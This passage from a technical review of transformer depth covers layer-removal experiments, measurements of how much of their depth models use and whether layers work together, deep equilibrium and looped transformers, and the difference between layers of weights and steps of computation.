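Some of the loss was in specific skills. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama made it much worse at arithmetic such as (7 + 5) − 6, even when it only had to produce the first token of the answer. Without layer 23, Qwen wrote far more code with unbalanced brackets. News summaries hardly got worse.

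### Why a model can lose layers and still need depth

A Llama-2-70B that has lost half its layers still has 40, so even the most striking result leaves a deep network.

A model can also work without any one of its layers but fail when several are removed. In an invented example, each of 12 layers adds 1 to the logit of the right answer, and the best wrong answer has a logit of 8.5. Removing any three layers leaves the right answer ahead, 9 to 8.5, but removing a fourth changes the answer. This would explain why Gromov and colleagues saw accuracy collapse suddenly while the loss on ordinary text, after repair, rose slowly and steadily. Each deletion shrinks the margin a little, but accuracy changes only when the margin is gone.

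Removing layers from a deep model can also make shallow models look worse or better than they would be if trained directly. The remaining layers learned to work with inputs that the missing layers helped produce, so the cut model may do worse than one trained at the smaller depth from the start. This happened with Turc and colleagues' two-layer student, which was built from the bottom of a 12-layer network. But the cut model may also do better, because its layers learned their weights inside a deep network, and ordinary training of a shallow one might never find weights as good.

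As with distillation, success is more informative than failure. The two-layer RoBERTa stayed within 3 points on QQP, which proves that two attention layers can reach that accuracy. The failures on GSM8K show only that this way of getting to 24 layers did not work, so 24 layers may still be enough for school mathematics.

### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied what each layer contributes by temporarily skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the outputs of the later layers changed. Most of their results are for Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten GSM8K problems. The changes were large when they skipped a layer in the first half and small when they skipped one in the second half, although skipping a second-half layer still affected the prediction of the next token. The second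 half had almost no effect on how the model processed tokens further along in the text.

Csordás and colleagues also fed the vector from each layer straight into the model's output layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. The predictions began to approach the final ones around the middle of the network. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the next-token probabilities and does not compute intermediate results that other layers use.

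Two further experiments suggest that extra depth does not bring new kinds of computation. The models did not rely more on their later layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions that chain together more facts. The researchers also trained linear maps to predict the vectors inside a 48-layer Qwen model from those inside a 28-layer one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the deeper model were a stretched version of the shallower one.

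Depth can still be useful despite these findings. In the same paper, it predicts the benchmark scores of 132 openly available models even after the researchers control for other aspects of scale. Small transformers they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps of a calculation, so the fixed pattern in the large models may come from how developers pretrain them.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, estimated how much of their depth models use. One measure finds the layer where outputs stop cancelling what is already in the vector and start reinforcing it. On GSM8K, this gave an effective depth of 20 for a 28-layer Qwen model and 46 for a 64-layer one, about three quarters of the layers in both. Another measure, based on when the intermediate predictions approach the final ones, gave 22 and 58. Models trained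 to reason at length showed no clear increase in effective depth.

The estimates depend on which measure is used, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are unstable. For one reasoning model, the second measure gave an effective depth of 1 on GSM8K and 24 on competition mathematics. Except for that estimate of 1, all their estimates are far above one or two layers.

### Testing whether layers work together

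If every layer worked only on the original word vectors, a designer could place all the layers side by side and get the same result from one very wide layer. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how far real models are from this case. Let h be the vector entering two layers, and let g₁(h) and g₂(h) be what each layer would add to it alone. The joint part is the change that the first layer causes in the second:

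g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h)

If the second layer would add 3 to some number on its own but adds 5 after the first layer has acted, the joint part is 2. For three or more layers, Kim and Lim subtract the contributions of all smaller groups, leaving only the effect of the whole group acting together.

They tested groups of two to six neighbouring layers in seven models with 410 million to 7 billion weights. The joint part, measured relative to the output of the group's last layer, grew during pretraining in all 35 combinations of model and group size. In Pythia-6.9B, the figure for groups of six rose from 0.02 before training to 1.40 at the end.

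Kim and Lim then deleted the joint part while the model was running. This always raised perplexity more than subtracting a random vector of the same length. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, perplexity rose 809-fold, compared with 2-fold for the random vector. The effect was much weaker in Amber-7B, where perplexity for groups of four layers rose 1.1-fold, compared with 1.04-fold for the random vector.

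These results rule out the idea that trained layers act independently, but they are compatible with the findings of Csordás and colleagues about the second half of the network. In a small Pythia model, the joint computation took place mostly in fairly early layers. Removing early layers also did the most damage. Deleting layers 1 to 3 of Pythia-6.9B without retraining raised perplexity from 19.3 to 4,859, while deleting layers 27 and 28 raised it to 32.4. Kim and Lim tested only groups of up to six neighbouring layers, so their results do not show whether a model needs 30 steps in a row.

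If the later layers are nearly independent, a network with fewer, wider layers might do their computation in parallel, but none of these studies built one.

### One wide layer applied many times

Another way to reduce the number of layers is to keep one set of weights and apply it repeatedly. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, give a construction that turns any plain feed-forward network into a network of this kind. A three-layer network computes

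z₁ = σ(W₀x + b₀)
z₂ = σ(W₁z₁ + b₁)
z₃ = σ(W₂z₂ + b₂)

The replacement has a single layer, whose vector has three blocks, one for each original layer. Each time the layer runs, it computes all three blocks at once:

- Block 1 becomes σ(W₀x + b₀), using the original input x, which the layer receives every time.
- Block 2 becomes σ(W₁ · old block 1 + b₁).
- Block 3 becomes σ(W₂ · old block 2 + b₂).

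| After application | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁ | leftover values | leftover values |
| 2 | z₁ | z₂ | leftover values |
| 3 | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |

After three applications, block 3 holds exactly the original network's output. The same method works for any number of layers L, using one layer applied L times whose width is the sum of the original widths. For 12 layers of width 768, the single layer has a width of 12 × 768 = 9,216.

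The construction saves no weights or computation. The wide layer's main matrix has 9,216 × 9,216 entries, or about 85 million, but only 6.5 million are nonzero, and these are the original weights W₁ to W₁₁. Each application also recomputes all 12 blocks, although only one of them is new, so the network does 144 block computations instead of 12. Bai and colleagues do not use this sparse layout in practice. They include the theorem to show that sharing weights loses almost no representation power.

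The proof is exact and relies on no unproved assumption, but it covers only plain feed-forward layers. A version for BERT would also need separate blocks for each layer's attention. More importantly, the wide layer must still run 12 times, because only z₁ is correct after the first run.

### Looped language models

*Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) traces weight sharing in transformers to the Universal Transformer of 2019, which in its simplest form applies one transformer layer repeatedly. ALBERT, a version of BERT published soon afterwards, shared the attention weights, the feed-forward weights or both across its layers. *Looped World Models* (2026) credits ALBERT with showing that full sharing was practical at BERT's scale.

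Recent looped language models usually repeat a block of several layers, often with separate layers before and after it. With the number of weights held fixed, extra passes through the block tend to help. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments that test this. In one, a 30-layer model with 125 million weights scored 46.3% on average on commonsense tests, and a version that applied each layer twice scored 47.0%. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights, scored 58.5% on HellaSwag with 8 passes through its block, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32. The last 16 passes added only 0.5 percentage points and nearly halved the model's speed.

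Repeating layers instead of using separate ones, with the number of steps fixed, gives mixed results. Le and colleagues report a comparison by Saunshi and colleagues (2025) in which every model ran 24 layers' worth of computation and was trained on 250 billion tokens.

| Separate layers | Times applied | Mathematics score, relative to 24 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | +5.0 points |
| 8 | 3 | −0.9 |
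| 6 | 4 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | −4.5 |

The 12-layer loop was better at mathematics than the ordinary model (34.3 against 29.3) but worse at predicting text (a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40).

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, used 116 training runs to measure more systematically how much performance models lose by sharing weights between layers. Each model ran 20 layers per token. The first two and last two had their own weights, and the 16 between them came from a block applied once, twice, four or eight times. The table compares the best model of each type for the same amount of training computation.

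| Times the block runs | Separate layers | Weights at equal width | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary transformer) | 20 | 100% | – |
| 2 | 12 | 61% | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 4 | 8 | 41% | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| 8 | 6 | 31% | 0.09 to 0.12 |

To predict the loss, they fitted a formula that counts each weight used r times as r^φ weights. If φ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new ones, and if φ were 0, repetition would add nothing. They found φ = 0.46, so a block that runs four times is worth about 1.9 separate blocks. A looped model with 410 million weights and four passes did as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary one with 1 billion.

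φ depends on the design. It rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues improved the connections between passes, and fell to 0.38 when they used a common shortcut that trains only the later passes. The disadvantage of sharing weights may therefore shrink as designs improve.

### Layers of weights and steps of computation

For these models, "one layer" can mean one layer of weights or one step of computation. *LoopCD* (2026) gives formulas for counting both. A model with p layers before the loop, k layers inside it, l layers after it and d passes through the loop has p + k + l layers of weights but takes p + kd + l steps. Huginn has 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 layers of weights and, with 32 passes, takes 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 steps.

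| Network | Layers of weights | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 12 |
| BERT-base without its top six layers | 6 | 6 |
| Wide-layer version of a 12-layer feed-forward network | 1 | 12 |
| Schwethelm and colleagues' model with eight passes | 6 | 20 |
| Huginn with 32 passes | 8 | 132 |

The layer-removal studies reduce weights and steps together, so they cannot show which of the two a task needs. The measurements by Csordás and colleagues and by Kim and Lim are about steps, because they test whether one computation uses the result of another. The wide-layer theorem and the comparisons at equal numbers of steps are about weights. The tests of the 125-million-weight model and Huginn vary the steps while keeping the weights fixed.

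The lower bounds on transformer depth apply to the number of steps, even when every step reuses the same layer, because a network that applies one layer k times is a special case of a k-layer network. If no k-layer transformer can recognise a language, as Yang and colleagues proved for some languages, no looped transformer with k steps can either. Applying the layer more times might overcome this limit, but making it wider would not.

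Recurrent networks instead take a step at each word, so the distilled BiLSTM and the one-layer recurrent language model of 2026 have one layer of weights but many steps. A single attention layer applied once has one layer of weights and takes only one step.
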